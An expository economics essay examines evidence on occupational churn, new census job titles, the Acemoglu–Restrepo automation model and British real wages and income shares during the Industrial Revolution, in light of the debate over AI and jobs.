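The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland had the same problem in *Changes in the Occupational Structure of the United States*, which covers 1860 to 2015. It sorted 268 occupations into 23 groups, but five did not fit cleanly into any one group. It put four of them where most of their workers seemed to belong. The fifth was "laborers", which was also an awkward category in Victorian England. Laborers were 9.6% of employment in 1860, so the bank gave them a group of their own.

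Broad groups make the matching more reliable, but they hide some of the change. Suppose that blacksmiths fall from 6% of employment to 3%, and machinists rise from 4% to 7%:

| | Start | End | Change, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacksmiths | 6% | 3% | 3 points |
| Machinists | 4% | 7% | 3 points |
| Churn, counted separately | | | 6 points |
| Metalworkers, counted together | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

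The numbers in this example are invented, but real data have the same problem. The Cleveland Fed acknowledges that its figures understate how much metalworking changed in the nineteenth century, because blacksmiths and machinists are both in the production group. Sometimes merging occupations is helpful. Machinists and tool and die makers do similar work, so it makes little sense to count a move from one to the other as upheaval.

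Merging two groups can never raise measured churn. If their shares change by $a$ and $b$, then

$$|a + b| \le |a| + |b|$$

with equality only when the changes go in the same direction or one of them is zero. So churn across 20 groups is a minimum for what a finer list would show, if the finer list were accurate. In practice it wouldn't be, because a finer list also picks up false changes, like the labourers who left out the word "agricultural".

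The Economic Policy Institute's *Change in occupational employment shares, by decade, 1940–2015* allows a rough comparison. It uses the data from ITIF's earlier study, which followed individual occupations, but its figures are about half of ITIF's. This is apparently because it counts each move between occupations once, as the Cleveland Fed does, while Deming's and ITIF's measures of churn count it twice.

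| Period | Cleveland Fed, 23 groups | Economic Policy Institute |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–50 | 10.7% | 13.4% |
| 1960–70 | 8.0% | 11.8% |
| 2005–15 (Cleveland), 2010–15 at a ten-year rate (EPI) | 4.3% | 6.1% |

As expected, the series with more detail is higher throughout. Both roughly halve by the end.

### Which findings hold up

The decline in farm work is too large for any of these problems to explain. In England and Wales, farm labourers were about 9% of people with an occupation in 1871 if none of the undefined labourers worked on farms, and about 14% if all of them did. By 2011 they were 0.2%. In the United States, farming, fishing and forestry fell from 43.2% of the labour force in 1860 to 1.2% in 2015 in the Cleveland Fed's data, which include workers of any age. Deming and colleagues, who count only workers aged 18 to 64, find almost the same fall.

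The slowdown in American churn between 1970 and 2015 is also a fairly safe finding. It appears in every series, and the Cleveland Fed still finds it when farming is left out. The job groups come from a modern list, which divides modern work finely and old work coarsely. Mathematical, scientific and engineering jobs are split into three groups, although together they employed only 0.1% of workers in 1860. Production jobs employed 14.2% that year but form a single group. The coarse grouping of old work probably hides more of the change in earlier periods than in recent ones, so the true slowdown may be larger.

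The ranking of individual decades is less certain. Deming and colleagues find the most churn between 1940 and 1970. The Cleveland Fed's two highest decades are the 1940s and the 1900s, but the 1900s rank that high only because of farming, without which their figure drops from 9.9% to 4.9%. In the Economic Policy Institute's series, the 1970s are almost level with the 1940s.

Growth figures for single occupations, such as "26 times as many", are the least reliable. Better records haven't solved the problem. The United States had four million more managers in 2023 than in 2013, and Deming and colleagues think that some of them are office supervisors whose employers now call them managers. Each such change of title moves a worker from one occupational group to another and adds to churn, so new titles for the same work could explain part of the faster change that Deming and colleagues find in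 recent years.

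## New job titles as evidence of new work

Bank of America's main figure is also based on new job titles. Lichtenberg reported the bank's claim that 60% of today's American jobs did not exist in 1940. The number comes from *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024), a study of job titles published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. *New Frontiers* makes a narrower claim, estimating that roughly 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that the census office had added to its index of occupations since 1940.

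### How a title enters the index

The US Census Bureau asks people to describe their jobs in their own words. Its coders sort the answers using an index that assigns each of about 35,000 job titles to one of a few hundred occupations. For example, the index puts "Artificial intelligence specialist" under computer scientists and systems analysts.

When coders keep finding a description that fits no title in the index, they tell their managers, who decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. "Tattooer" entered the 1950 edition, "Mental-health counselor" the 1970 edition and "Cybersecurity analyst" the 2018 edition. Adding a title can take decades. Orville and Wilbur Wright gave their occupation as "Merchant, bicycle" in the 1900 census and "Inventor, aeroplane" in the 1910 census, but "Airplane designer" did not enter the index until 1950.

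The Bureau does not mark which titles are new, and it often rewords old ones. Autor and colleagues therefore compared each edition with the one before, first by computer and then by hand, and removed titles that only reworded old ones. They did not count "Software applications developer", for instance, because the index already had "Software developer". They kept a title if it added a specialisation, a method or tool, or a requirement for training. As a check, they measured how often the titles appeared in digitised books. The typical new title entered the index around the time its use in print peaked, or in the decade before.

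The Bureau rarely removes a title, so the index is much worse at recording work that has disappeared than work that is new. It can't show how much old work vanished over the same period.

### From titles to workers

The Bureau does not publish how many people hold each title, so Autor and colleagues had to estimate it. For each occupation, they multiplied the number of workers by the share of titles that were new:

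$$\text{workers in new titles} = \frac{\text{new titles}}{\text{all titles}} \times \text{workers in the occupation}$$

If an occupation has 200 titles and ten are new, the method counts 5% of its workers as doing new work. This is accurate only if new titles have as many holders, on average, as old ones. "Sommelier" entered the index in 2010, and the method would assign it as many workers as any other title in its occupation, including the one ordinary waiters use.

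Autor and colleagues call their results approximate. They tested the method on the 1940 census, whose original answers are now public. Occupations with a larger share of new titles had more workers in those titles, but the increase was less than one for one. Using the same method, they estimate that 74% of professionals and 46% of production workers in 2018 held job titles added since 1940.

### Why a later count found 18%

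Two years later, the same four economists used a better source in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026). It consisted of confidential answers from about 18 million workers in a large census survey, covering 2011 and 2014 to 2023. They matched each written answer to the closest title in the index within the same occupation. By this count, 18.3% of workers held titles that had entered the index since 1970.

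The two papers cover different periods and use different methods, but the 2026 paper also applies the old method to the new period, which makes it possible to separate the two:

| Titles added since | Method | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | Share of titles that are new | about 60% |
| 1970 | Share of titles that are new | 32.8% |
| 1970 | What workers wrote | 18.3% |

Counting only titles introduced since 1970, instead of since 1940, lowers the share of workers in new titles from 60% to 33%. A direct count from workers' own answers lowers it further, to 18%. The old method's largest error was in sales, where it put 45% of workers in new titles and the direct count found 7%. In health services its estimate was too low, at 43% compared with 54% in the direct count.

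The direct count is probably too low, because it treats weak matches to new titles as old work and misses every title that appeared after 2018. The old method overcounts workers in recent titles because it assumes that a title has its full number of workers as soon as it enters the index.

Nobody has a direct count of today's workers in titles added since 1940, because the Bureau changed its occupation codes too much in the 1970s. If the old method overstated the share for the longer period by the same proportion as for the shorter one, the 60% would fall to about a third. The true figure may be higher, since titles from the 1940s have had much longer to attract workers.

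Even the lower numbers support the optimists, since nearly one worker in five (18.3%) has a speciality that was too rare to be listed in the index 50 years earlier. In 1950, 7.2% of workers held titles added in the previous two decades, which is about the same rate per decade. Autor and colleagues warn against reading this as proof of a steady pace, because workers do not move into new titles at a constant rate.

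### What a new title shows

Bank of America replaced "job titles" with "jobs", but a new title does not necessarily mean a new job. In the working-paper version of *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2022) wrote that new work "is not usually fundamentally different from prior work". A solar electrician is an electrician who knows solar installations, and a fingernail technician is a beautician who specialises in nails. People worked as sommeliers long before the title counted as new in 2010. The bank says its own examples of new jobs, such as data scientists and social media managers, "barely existed" 20 years ago.

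A new title therefore shows that enough people do a kind of work for the census office to notice it, but people may have done that work before. The 60% figure does not mean that 60% of the jobs of 1940 have disappeared, or that the people who lost old jobs got the new ones.

Many new titles have little to do with technology. In the 2026 paper, Autor and colleagues used an AI model to sort 28,007 new titles into those that technology had plausibly created, such as wind turbine erector, and others, such as drama therapist and conference planner. The model classified 55% of the titles as technology-linked, but only about a third of the workers in new titles held one of these. Most of the other workers had titles that arose from changes in tastes, incomes or the age of the population. Technology may still have helped to create those jobs by making customers richer, as ITIF argued about the 1960s.

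Titles can also understate how much work has changed, because official lists are slow to add new ones. *Noise is Signal* (2026), a study of job advertisements, found 118 for prompt engineers, who write instructions for AI models. In June 2026, a search for "prompt engineer" in the official O*NET database returned 20 results, none of which described the job.

### Displacement and reinstatement

Counts of new job titles show that new work appeared while machines took over old work, but they don't explain when the new work is enough to make up for the loss. The standard model, from *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019), treats production as a range of tasks, each of which can be done by people or machines. Making a shirt, for example, takes design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and marketing.

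They place the tasks on a line that runs from $N-1$ to $N$, with the newest at the top. Machines do every task up to a point $I$, and people do the tasks above it. In the simplest case, where each task always takes the same fraction of total spending, labour's share of tasks is also its share of income:

$$\text{labour share} = N - I$$

Automation raises $I$, which displaces people and lowers labour's share, while new tasks raise $N$, which reinstates people and increases that share. Automation also lowers costs and raises output, which increases demand for the work people still do. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the productivity effect.

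Suppose that an economy produces $1,000 of output, with $N = 1$ and $I = 0.4$. Labour does 0.6 of the tasks and earns $600. Then automation raises $I$ to 0.5:

| | Labour's share | Output | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 0.6 | $1,000 | $600 |
| Automation, output up 10% | 0.5 | $1,100 | $550 |
| Automation, output up 30% | 0.5 | $1,300 | $650 |
| The same, plus new tasks ($N = 1.1$) | 0.6 | $1,300 | $780 |

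Total wages fall unless automation raises output by at least 20%. In the last row, new tasks fill the top tenth of the line, and the oldest tenth, which machines were doing, drops out of production. Labour's share returns to 0.6, so total wages rise by 30%, as much as output.

A mediocre technology can be worse for workers than an excellent one. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the mediocre kind "so-so technologies" and give the example of automated customer service, which replaces staff but saves too little money to create much demand for work elsewhere.

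When spending on each task is not fixed, the labour share also depends on prices:

$$s_L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{1-\Gamma}{\Gamma}\left(\dfrac{R/A_K}{W/A_L}\right)^{1-\sigma}}$$

Here Γ is labour's share of tasks, adjusted for how productive people and machines are at them. $W$ is the wage, $R$ is the cost of renting capital, and $A_L$ and $A_K$ are the productivity of labour and capital. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. If σ is 1, the formula reduces to Γ, which is then $N - I$. Acemoglu and Restrepo set σ to 0.8, which is close enough to 1 that the result depends mostly on the division of tasks and little on prices.

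As horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread through American farming between about 1850 and 1870, labour's share of farm income fell from 33% to 17%. But production and employment moved from farms to industry, where labour's share was higher and rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890. Acemoglu and Restrepo interpret that rise as a sign of new tasks for people in factories and offices.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how much automation displaced labour and new tasks reinstated it across the US private economy after the Second World War. From 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced the demand for labour by 0.48% a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.47%, so they almost cancelled out. From 1987 to 2017, displacement grew to 0.70% a year and reinstatement fell to 0.35%. Over those 30 years the gap reduced the demand for labour by about 10%.

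These estimates are indirect, because Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred new tasks from labour shares rather than observing them. They took the change in each industry's labour share, subtracted the part that changes in wages and capital costs could explain, and counted any remaining fall as displacement and any remaining rise as reinstatement. The method assumes competitive markets, so if firms gained the power to raise prices without raising wages, it would count the resulting fall in labour share as automation.

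### Testing the model with patents

Autor and colleagues tested the same idea with more direct evidence in the 2024 paper, using the text of American patents issued between 1920 and 2018. If a patent's wording resembled the description of what workers in an occupation do, they counted it as automation for that occupation. If it resembled the occupation's titles in the census index, which they took to describe what the occupation produces, they counted it as augmentation, meaning that it makes the occupation's output better or more varied.

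The method classifies a 1976 patent for an "Automatic mail processing apparatus" as automation for mail handlers, and a 1999 patent for strengthening and repairing fingernails as augmentation for beauty workers. The same patent can be augmentation for one occupation and automation for another. For example, software for storing confidential records helps computer scientists and replaces billing clerks.

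Occupations with many augmentation patents usually had many automation patents too. An occupation with 10% more augmentation patents gained new titles about 2% faster over a decade, but automation patents made no clear difference once augmentation was taken into account. Since the index supplied both the new titles and the text used to identify augmentation patents, the link could be partly circular. Autor and colleagues got similar results after removing the new titles from the index before matching the patents.

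To test whether the patents caused the changes, the paper uses breakthroughs from 20 years earlier, defined as patents unlike earlier ones but similar to later ones. A breakthrough leads to more patents in the same field two decades later, and its timing is unlikely to depend on demand for a particular occupation at that later date. The table compares this method with a plain regression, showing the estimated effect of 10% more patents of each kind on an occupation's employment over a decade, relative to other occupations in the same industry.

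| Patents | Method | 1940–1980 | 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | Plain regression | +0.21% | +0.08% |
| Augmentation | Breakthroughs | +0.52% | +0.28% |
| Automation | Plain regression | −0.03% | −0.20% |
| Automation | Breakthroughs | −0.28% | −0.51% |

Augmentation raised employment both before and after 1980, and automation lowered it. The losses from automation were larger after 1980, while the gains from augmentation did not grow and seem to have shrunk. This change is clearer in the plain regressions than in the breakthrough estimates, which are very imprecise for the earlier period. Autor and colleagues say their measures are too new to settle whether automation has accelerated, but Acemoglu and Restrepo reached the same result with quite different data.

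Like churn, the test compares occupations with each other, so it cannot show whether technology raised or lowered total employment.

New titles also depended on customer demand. Occupations that lost business to Chinese imports after 1990 gained fewer new titles than similar occupations, and occupations that gained business as the population's age mix changed gained more. The 2026 paper also examines the Second World War, when the government paid for large factories in some American counties. By 1950, new work's share of employment was 0.35 percentage points higher in those counties than in similar ones, though the two groups had not differed in 1940.

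### Who gets new work, and what it pays

New work differs from more of the same work partly in who does it. Workers with more education are more likely to hold new titles, even within the same detailed occupation. In 1950 more than four in ten workers in new titles had production or clerical jobs, whereas in the recent data more than four in ten are professionals or managers. For workers without a degree, new work has moved towards health and personal services. According to MIT Stone Center's 2026 paper *What makes new work different from more work?*, these jobs tend to be less well paid and less specialised than the earlier factory and office jobs.

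New work also pays slightly more. Workers in new titles earn about 1.8% more than similar workers in the same occupation, industry and county. The premium is 3.8% for technology-linked titles and 1.0% for the others. It is largest for the newest titles:

| Title entered the index | Pay compared with similar workers in old titles |
|---|---|
| 2000–2018 | +4.7% |
| 1980–2000 | +1.6% |
| 1970–1980 | −0.8% |

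Autor and colleagues think that new work pays more because few people yet have the skills for it, and that the premium fades as others learn them. The data would look the same if demand for those skills fell, or if the newest titles happened to be better paid from the start. More able workers, who would have earned more anyway, may also move into new work. Workers who held new titles in 1940 still earned about 1% more in 1950. This suggests that they had learned something useful, but the difference is small and shrinks further after allowing for their 1940 earnings.

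If the explanation is right, labour needs a continual supply of new work to keep its share of income, because each new skill eventually stops being scarce.

### People did the new tasks better

The evidence from job titles rests on the assumption that when new tasks appeared, people were better at them than machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo build this into their model by giving labour its greatest advantage over capital in the newest tasks. They note that some new tasks, such as automated detection, suit machines better, and they leave those out of the model.

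The census index can't test the assumption, because a title enters it only after enough people have written it on a form. Ranking billions of web pages for a search engine is a task that did not exist in 1940, but computers have done nearly all of it, so it never became anyone's job title. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure new tasks for machines. Their figures therefore show how many people work in the specialities that people took up, but not what share of all new tasks went to people.

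The pay premium offers some support for the assumption, since employers who paid extra for a scarce human skill presumably had no cheaper machine that could do the same work. But this is evidence only about the machines of the time. Every title counted in the 60% and the 18% had entered the index by 2018, four years before ChatGPT. No machine could then take on an unfamiliar office task from written instructions. In the worked example above, if machines had done the new tasks too, labour's share would have stayed at 0.5 and total wages at $650 instead of rising to $780.

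## Real wages in the British Industrial Revolution

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, output can grow for decades while pay stands still. Economists' usual example is Britain in the early nineteenth century. Allen (2009) found in *Engels' pause* that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage rose by only 12%. The real wage then grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123% between 1840 and 1900 while output per worker rose by 90%.

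By Allen's figures, output per worker in 1900 was about 2.8 times its 1780 level, and the real wage was about 2.5 times its 1780 level. Pay eventually rose with productivity, as the optimists' argument requires, but two generations of workers saw little of the increase.

Carl Frey, who co-wrote the 2013 estimate of jobs at risk from computers, repeated the 46% and 12% figures in a 2019 book as a warning about AI. Economic historians have since corrected the 46% figure and still disagree about the 12%.

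### Building a real-wage series

Britain had no national survey of pay in 1780, so historians work from the account books of farms, estates and building sites. Most entries record payment for a day's work, partly because a day labourer could appear in the books hundreds of times a year and a man on a yearly contract only once. To get from day rates to a standard of living, historians need several other quantities:

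$$\text{real earnings} = \frac{(\text{day rate} \times \text{days worked}) + \text{food and lodging from the employer}}{\text{cost of the basket}}$$

The basket is a fixed list of what a worker buys in a year. Allen's "respectability" basket contains food and drink providing 2,500 calories a day, linen for clothes, candles, lamp oil, fuel and an allowance for rent. A man whose yearly pay buys two baskets can support himself and a wife. A couple with three children needs about 3.25 baskets.

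Small errors in these quantities make a big difference. Suppose that a labourer's day rate rises from 12 pence to 18 pence over sixty years, that he gets no food or lodging from his employer, and that he works 250 days a year at the start. The rise in his real earnings depends on how many days he works at the end and how much prices have risen:

| | Basket costs 40% more | Basket costs 30% more |
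|---|---|---|
| Still works 250 days | +7% | +15% |
| Now works 300 days | +29% | +38% |

The day rate, which is the only number that the account books supply, is the same in all four cases.

The result also depends on whose pay the series covers. Allen raised an index of manual workers' wages by 14% in every year to allow for the higher earnings of salaried and self-employed people. This raises the level of wages but doesn't change their growth rate. If salaried people's pay grew faster than manual workers' pay, Allen's average grows too slowly.

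### Why estimates of the rise run from 12% to 46%

*Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) gives four estimates of the rise in real wages between 1780 and 1840. The lowest is from *Pessimism Perpetuated* (Feinstein, 1998), and the next lowest is Allen's version of Feinstein's estimate. *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2018) found faster growth, and the economic historian Gregory Clark found the fastest.

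| Estimate | Rise, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, Crafts's correction | 39% |
| Real wage, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wage, Allen's cost-of-living index | 18% |
| Real wage, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wage, Clark | 46.5% |

Allen derived his 46% figure for output growth from estimates that Crafts and Knick Harley published in 1992. In those estimates, output per worker grew by 0.38% a year from 1780 to 1830, and Phyllis Deane's figures give 1.45% a year for the 1830s. Crafts calculates that these rates amount to 39% growth over the sixty years. Annual estimates that Stephen Broadberry and others published in 2015 give 38%.

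Crafts also points out that Allen's real wages grew 18%, not the 12% attributed to him, because Allen divided Feinstein's money wages by his own cost-of-living index. With both corrections, output per worker grew about twice as much as wages, compared with nearly four times as much in the original figures.

Feinstein made new estimates of pay and prices for male and female manual workers from 1770 to 1870, then adjusted earnings for unemployment, the number of dependants per worker, and the costs of living in towns. After these adjustments, the average working-class family's standard of living rose by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Allen's real wage index, which leaves out these adjustments, rose by 42% between 1780 and 1850. The two price indexes are similar, so much of the difference probably comes from the adjustments, since a higher wage did less for a family that had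 more children to feed or went longer without work.

Clark's estimate is higher mainly because the cost of living rose less in the price index he used. In an earlier paper, *Pessimism Preserved* (2007), Allen compared Clark's index with Feinstein's part by part, accepting some of Clark's changes as improvements and rejecting many others. He then built a new index from the parts of each that he judged best, and it came out much closer to Feinstein's. This result depends on his judgement, but he adds that even Clark's series shows a milder pause in wage growth.

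Clark also thinks that output grew more slowly than Crafts and Harley estimated, and so concludes that workers gained more than anyone else. His figure for national income in 1801 is much higher than older estimates, which implies less growth afterwards. He defended it by arguing that rents in charity records were too high to fit the tax returns, so people must have been evading tax. Allen replied that the charity rents were for new lettings. New tenants pay more than the average tenant during inflation, so these rents overstate what property earned in 1801.

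### Pay by the year

Most estimates of yearly income assume that people worked 250 days, which is a modern five-day week with two weeks' holiday. Humphries and Weisdorf avoided this assumption by collecting 6,800 payments to English men on yearly contracts between 1260 and 1850. Many of these men also got board and lodging, which Humphries and Weisdorf valued at the cost of one of Allen's baskets. They checked this value against the cash that some employers paid in place of board, and the amounts matched fairly well.

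Humphries and Weisdorf also divided yearly pay by the day rate to calculate how many days a day labourer needed to work to earn as much as a man on a yearly contract. He needed fewer than 150 days a year in the medieval period and well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution. This calculation is valid only if men could move freely between the two kinds of work, so that both paid about the same over a year. The historian Hans-Joachim Voth's estimate from court records does not rely on that assumption and goes as high as 330 days.

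If this is right, some of the 35% rise came from extra work, and daily pay rose by less. Humphries and Weisdorf themselves say that workers probably made their gains by working longer years. But the same correction applies to output. Allen did not adjust for a longer working year, and he acknowledges that some of the growth he measured in output per worker may have come from people working more.

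The men in this series may also not be typical of the average worker. Only 14% of the payments come from the north of England, where factories spread first, and by 1871 only about 16% of hired farm workers were on yearly contracts. Humphries and Weisdorf left out men with specialist training and assumed that competition between employers kept unskilled pay similar across the economy.

Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, found that in Lancashire, the centre of the cotton industry, building workers' real wages rose steadily, while those of men in cotton mills rose after a dip during the wars with France. Farm workers' wages barely changed, and hand-loom weavers' wages collapsed. Allen argues that the national average stayed flat because gains in the growing trades cancelled out losses in the hand trades. A wage series based on farm servants and other unskilled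 men would miss most of those losses.

Crafts argues less fully against the higher estimates. He says only that there is no good reason to prefer Clark's wages or Humphries and Weisdorf's, and he uses Allen's to test whether Allen's conclusions survive better figures for output and prices. His conclusion is more optimistic than Allen's, and it is more persuasive because he reaches it from the same money wages.

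The lower estimates seem the better guide to what an ordinary manual worker earned for a given amount of work. The 35% figure may still be about right for the annual income of an unskilled man who could find work all year.

### Two price indexes for the same wage

Crafts divided the same money wages first by the cost of living, for the consumption wage, and then by the price of British output, for the product wage. The table shows both, rounded to whole numbers, with 1770 set to 100:

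| Year | Consumption wage | Product wage | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1780 | 105 | 97 | 104 |
| 1790 | 109 | 98 | 104 |
| 1800 | 109 | 104 | 114 |
| 1810 | 110 | 110 | 119 |
| 1820 | 112 | 112 | 116 |
| 1830 | 114 | 124 | 125 |
| 1840 | 127 | 140 | 144 |
| 1850 | 149 | 165 | 154 |
| 1860 | 155 | 167 | 164 |

Between 1770 and 1840, output per worker rose by 43.9%, the consumption wage by 27.1% and the product wage by 39.8%. The two wages differ because the cost of living rose about 10% more than the price of British output.

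For example, suppose a mill pays a spinner 100 pence a week and sells yarn at 10 pence a pound, so the weekly wage equals the price of ten pounds of yarn. If the price of yarn falls to 5 pence while the wage and the price of bread stay the same, the wage equals the price of twenty pounds of yarn. The product wage has doubled, but the spinner can buy no more bread than before. Unless the spinner's output more than doubles, the mill is no better off either, and only the buyers of yarn gain.

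Many of the buyers of British goods were foreigners. Exports such as cotton cloth became much cheaper, and by 1840 Britain had to sell about 80% more goods abroad than in 1801 to pay for the same imports. Workers gained from cheaper cloth too, but they spent much of their money on food and rent.

The consumption wage is the right measure of whether workers were better off. On Crafts's figures they were, but only slightly and very late. The consumption wage rose by less than 5% between 1790 and 1830, while output per worker rose by about 20%. Somebody who started work at 15 in 1790 would have been 55 by the end of that period.

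The product wage is the right measure of whether employers kept the gains, because it compares what a worker costs with the price of what the worker makes. It lagged behind output per worker until 1800, had almost caught up by 1830, and was ahead by 1850. The comparison also depends on the starting year. From 1780 to 1840, the product wage grew by 44% and output per worker by 38%.

In 1840, the gap between output per worker and the consumption wage was 17 points. About 13 of those points come from the different price indexes used for the two measures, and only about four from pay falling behind the value of what workers produced. Crafts concludes that Engels' pause, if the term is useful at all, fits the late eighteenth century better than the early nineteenth, and that it was shorter and shallower than most economists believe.

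Crafts mainly argues that there was little growth to share. In the fifty years after 1770, output per worker rose by 15.9%, about 0.3% a year, and the consumption wage rose by 11.6%. Deane and Cole had estimated in 1962 that output per worker grew by 1.3% a year between 1800 and 1830, but newer estimates put it at 0.31%. Anyone relying on the old figure would think that workers had missed out on a boom.

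### Population, war and the price of bread

Apart from machines, population growth is probably the most important cause of slow wage growth. The population grew by about 0.36% a year between 1700 and 1770 and by 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820. Models of the pre-industrial economy suggest that real wages fell if the population grew faster than a little under 0.5% a year. By 1820 there were about 35% more people than that limit allowed. Crafts calculates that in earlier centuries that many extra people would have cut real wages by about a quarter. Wages rose instead, which he calls "really quite a good outcome".

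Allen simulated the British economy to test the effect of population growth. When he removed population growth, wages rose almost in step with output and the pause disappeared. When he held productivity growth at its pre-industrial rate, there was no economic growth and no change in inequality. The pause in his model therefore depends on both new technology and a growing population. Population grew just as fast after 1860, but by then investment had caught up with the need for houses, towns and equipment, and wages kept pace with output.

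This cause is weaker today, because most rich countries' populations grow much more slowly than Britain's did then. An optimist can fairly say that a modern economy would not have to house and equip so many new workers while it adopted AI.

The Economist blames war and grain tariffs. Bad harvests and the Napoleonic Wars made food expensive at the beginning of the nineteenth century, and the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain, kept it expensive until Parliament repealed them in 1846. This partly fits Humphries and Weisdorf's series, in which real incomes had been growing since about 1600 but suffered their most significant reversal during the wars with France between 1792 and 1802.

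But the timing of the later wage gains does not fit the cheaper-bread explanation. The wars ended in 1815, yet the consumption wage rose by only about 2% in the 1820s. It then rose by 11% in the 1830s, while the Corn Laws were still in force. In the 1840s, the decade of repeal, it rose by 17%, but the product wage rose by 18%. If cheaper bread had been the main reason, the consumption wage should have risen faster than the product wage, because food was a bigger part of what workers bought than of what Britain produced.

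Expensive food also cannot explain why wages in different trades moved apart, because it lowers everybody's real wage. In Lancashire, builders and mill workers gained while hand-loom weavers lost most of their income.

Allen sets war and tariffs aside for a different reason. His simulation reproduces the pause without them, so he suggests that they were "just incidental". This is weak evidence, because a simulation can reproduce the pause without war and tariffs even if they affected it. They probably made the pause deeper, at least until 1815.

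These causes are hard to separate from the effects of machines, because expensive food and cheap cotton both widen the gap between the consumption wage and the product wage. War and tariffs helped make food expensive, and machines made cotton cheap. Crafts's figures show how large the gap was, but not how much of it came from expensive food and how much from cheap cotton.

### Engels' pause in the AI debate

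In August 2025 James Pethokoukis, a columnist who is usually optimistic about technology, wrote in the Washington Post that AI might bring another Engels' pause. He worried that this time politicians would slow innovation instead of waiting for wages to recover. In December the think tank ITIF replied in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*. It argued that many prominent economic historians reject the story of a fifty-year wait, that labour's share of income changed little between 1820 and 1870, and that war debt, bad harvests and slow productivity growth held wages back.

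Crafts's figures support ITIF's claims about productivity and its claim that capitalists did not take most of the gains. But they don't support the claim that workers gained quickly, since the consumption wage rose by less than 12% in the first fifty years. As evidence of large gains after 1820, ITIF quotes what appears to be a 1983 article by Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson. Feinstein's estimates, published fifteen years later, contradict it.

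Allen coined the phrase "Engels' pause," but ITIF also attributes it to Engels and tells readers to distrust it for that reason. The dispute about wages would be the same without Engels' writings.

If wages rose slowly in this period mainly because productivity did, pessimists lose their best example of a technology that made a country much richer while its workers got nothing. Crafts advises economists who want an example of rapid labour-saving progress that badly hurt labour's share of income to look elsewhere. But optimists can't use the period to predict what will happen if AI makes productivity grow quickly, because Britain's grew slowly.

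The journalist Sarah O'Connor thinks wage data are the wrong place to look for lessons, as she writes in her 2026 Financial Times column *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?* She calls the figures patchy and unreliable, and points out that British workers then had no universal suffrage, legal trade unions or modern welfare state. Even if historians could agree on how wages behaved then, there would be little reason to expect the same now.

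Her point about institutions is sound and counts against using the pause to forecast in either direction. The figures are still useful for checking the historical claim that pay rose with productivity. The estimates differ less on that question than they appear to, because all of them show higher real wages in 1840 than in 1780, and even Clark's, the most optimistic, includes a period of slow growth.

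O'Connor's main complaint is that wage series leave out much of what people fought over at the time, including health, working hours, child labour, security and independence. For example, if Humphries and Weisdorf are right, many labourers earned more per year partly because they worked more days. The extra income appears in the series as a gain, but the lost days of rest do not appear.

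## Labour's and capital's shares of income

If pay lagged behind output during the Industrial Revolution, somebody other than workers must have received the difference. Engels thought that the industrialists did. This can be tested with changes in the labour share, which can be calculated from two series that Crafts compiled, the product wage and output per worker.

Total pay is the money wage $w$ times the number of workers $L$. National income is real output $Y$ times its price $p$. Dividing the first by the second gives

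$$\text{labour share} = \frac{wL}{pY} = \frac{w/p}{Y/L} = \frac{\text{product wage}}{\text{output per worker}}$$

so the share rises when the product wage grows faster than output per worker, and falls when it grows more slowly.

### Britain, 1770 to 1860

The two series are indexes, not amounts in pounds, so they show only how the share changed from a known starting point. Crafts started from 55.8% in 1800, which is Allen's average for the 1790s. Between 1800 and 1840 the product wage rose from 104.2 to 139.8 and output per worker from 113.8 to 143.9:

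$$55.8\% \times \frac{139.8/104.2}{143.9/113.8} = 59.2\%$$

Labour's share went up by more than three points. Putting the consumption wage, which rose from 109.3 to 127.1, into the same formula gives a different answer:

$$55.8\% \times \frac{127.1/109.3}{143.9/113.8} = 51.3\%$$

In the second calculation, labour seems to have lost more than four points, although the workers and their money wages are the same as in the first. That result is wrong as a measure of shares, because expensive bread makes a spinner poorer without transferring the loss to the mill owner.

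Allen had to use the consumption wage in 2009 because nobody had yet published annual estimates of the price of British output. His figure for 1840, an average of the ten years up to then, is 49.0%. The other two points or so probably come from his older output figures and ten-year averages.

He did check whether price changes were driving his result. When he divided money wages by money income, which requires no price index, labour's share still fell, from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. This is a fair answer to the complaint about prices, but it relies on Deane and Cole's old estimates of national income, which he had adjusted for Feinstein's wages. The two economists therefore disagree about both the size of the British economy and how to deflate wages.

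Most other estimates are closer to Crafts, who collected them for comparison:

| Estimate | Labour, about 1800 | Labour, about 1840 | Land, about 1840 | Capital, about 1840 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen, 2009 | 55.8% | 49.0% | 12.5% | 38.5% |
| Allen, 2019 (for 1798 and 1846) | 56.6% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 33.2% |
| Crafts | 55.8% | 59.2% | 12.5% | 28.3% |
| Clark | 57.7% | 64.5% | 10.8% | 24.7% |

The second row is the most informative. For that article, Allen used social tables, in which writers of the time estimated how many families belonged to each class and what they earned. Calculating labour's share from these tables requires no wage or price index, and the results show no fall.

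Crafts estimates that profits rose from 17.2% of income in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, while land rent fell from 21.8% to 8.5%. He describes this shift from landlords to factory owners as a redistribution "between vieux riche and nouveau riche". He had no direct measure of profits and counted whatever remained after wages and rent as profit, so any error in the wage figures carries over into the profit figures. The profit share clearly rose over the period, but the size of the rise depends on the end year, since his estimate for 1850 is only 24.2%.

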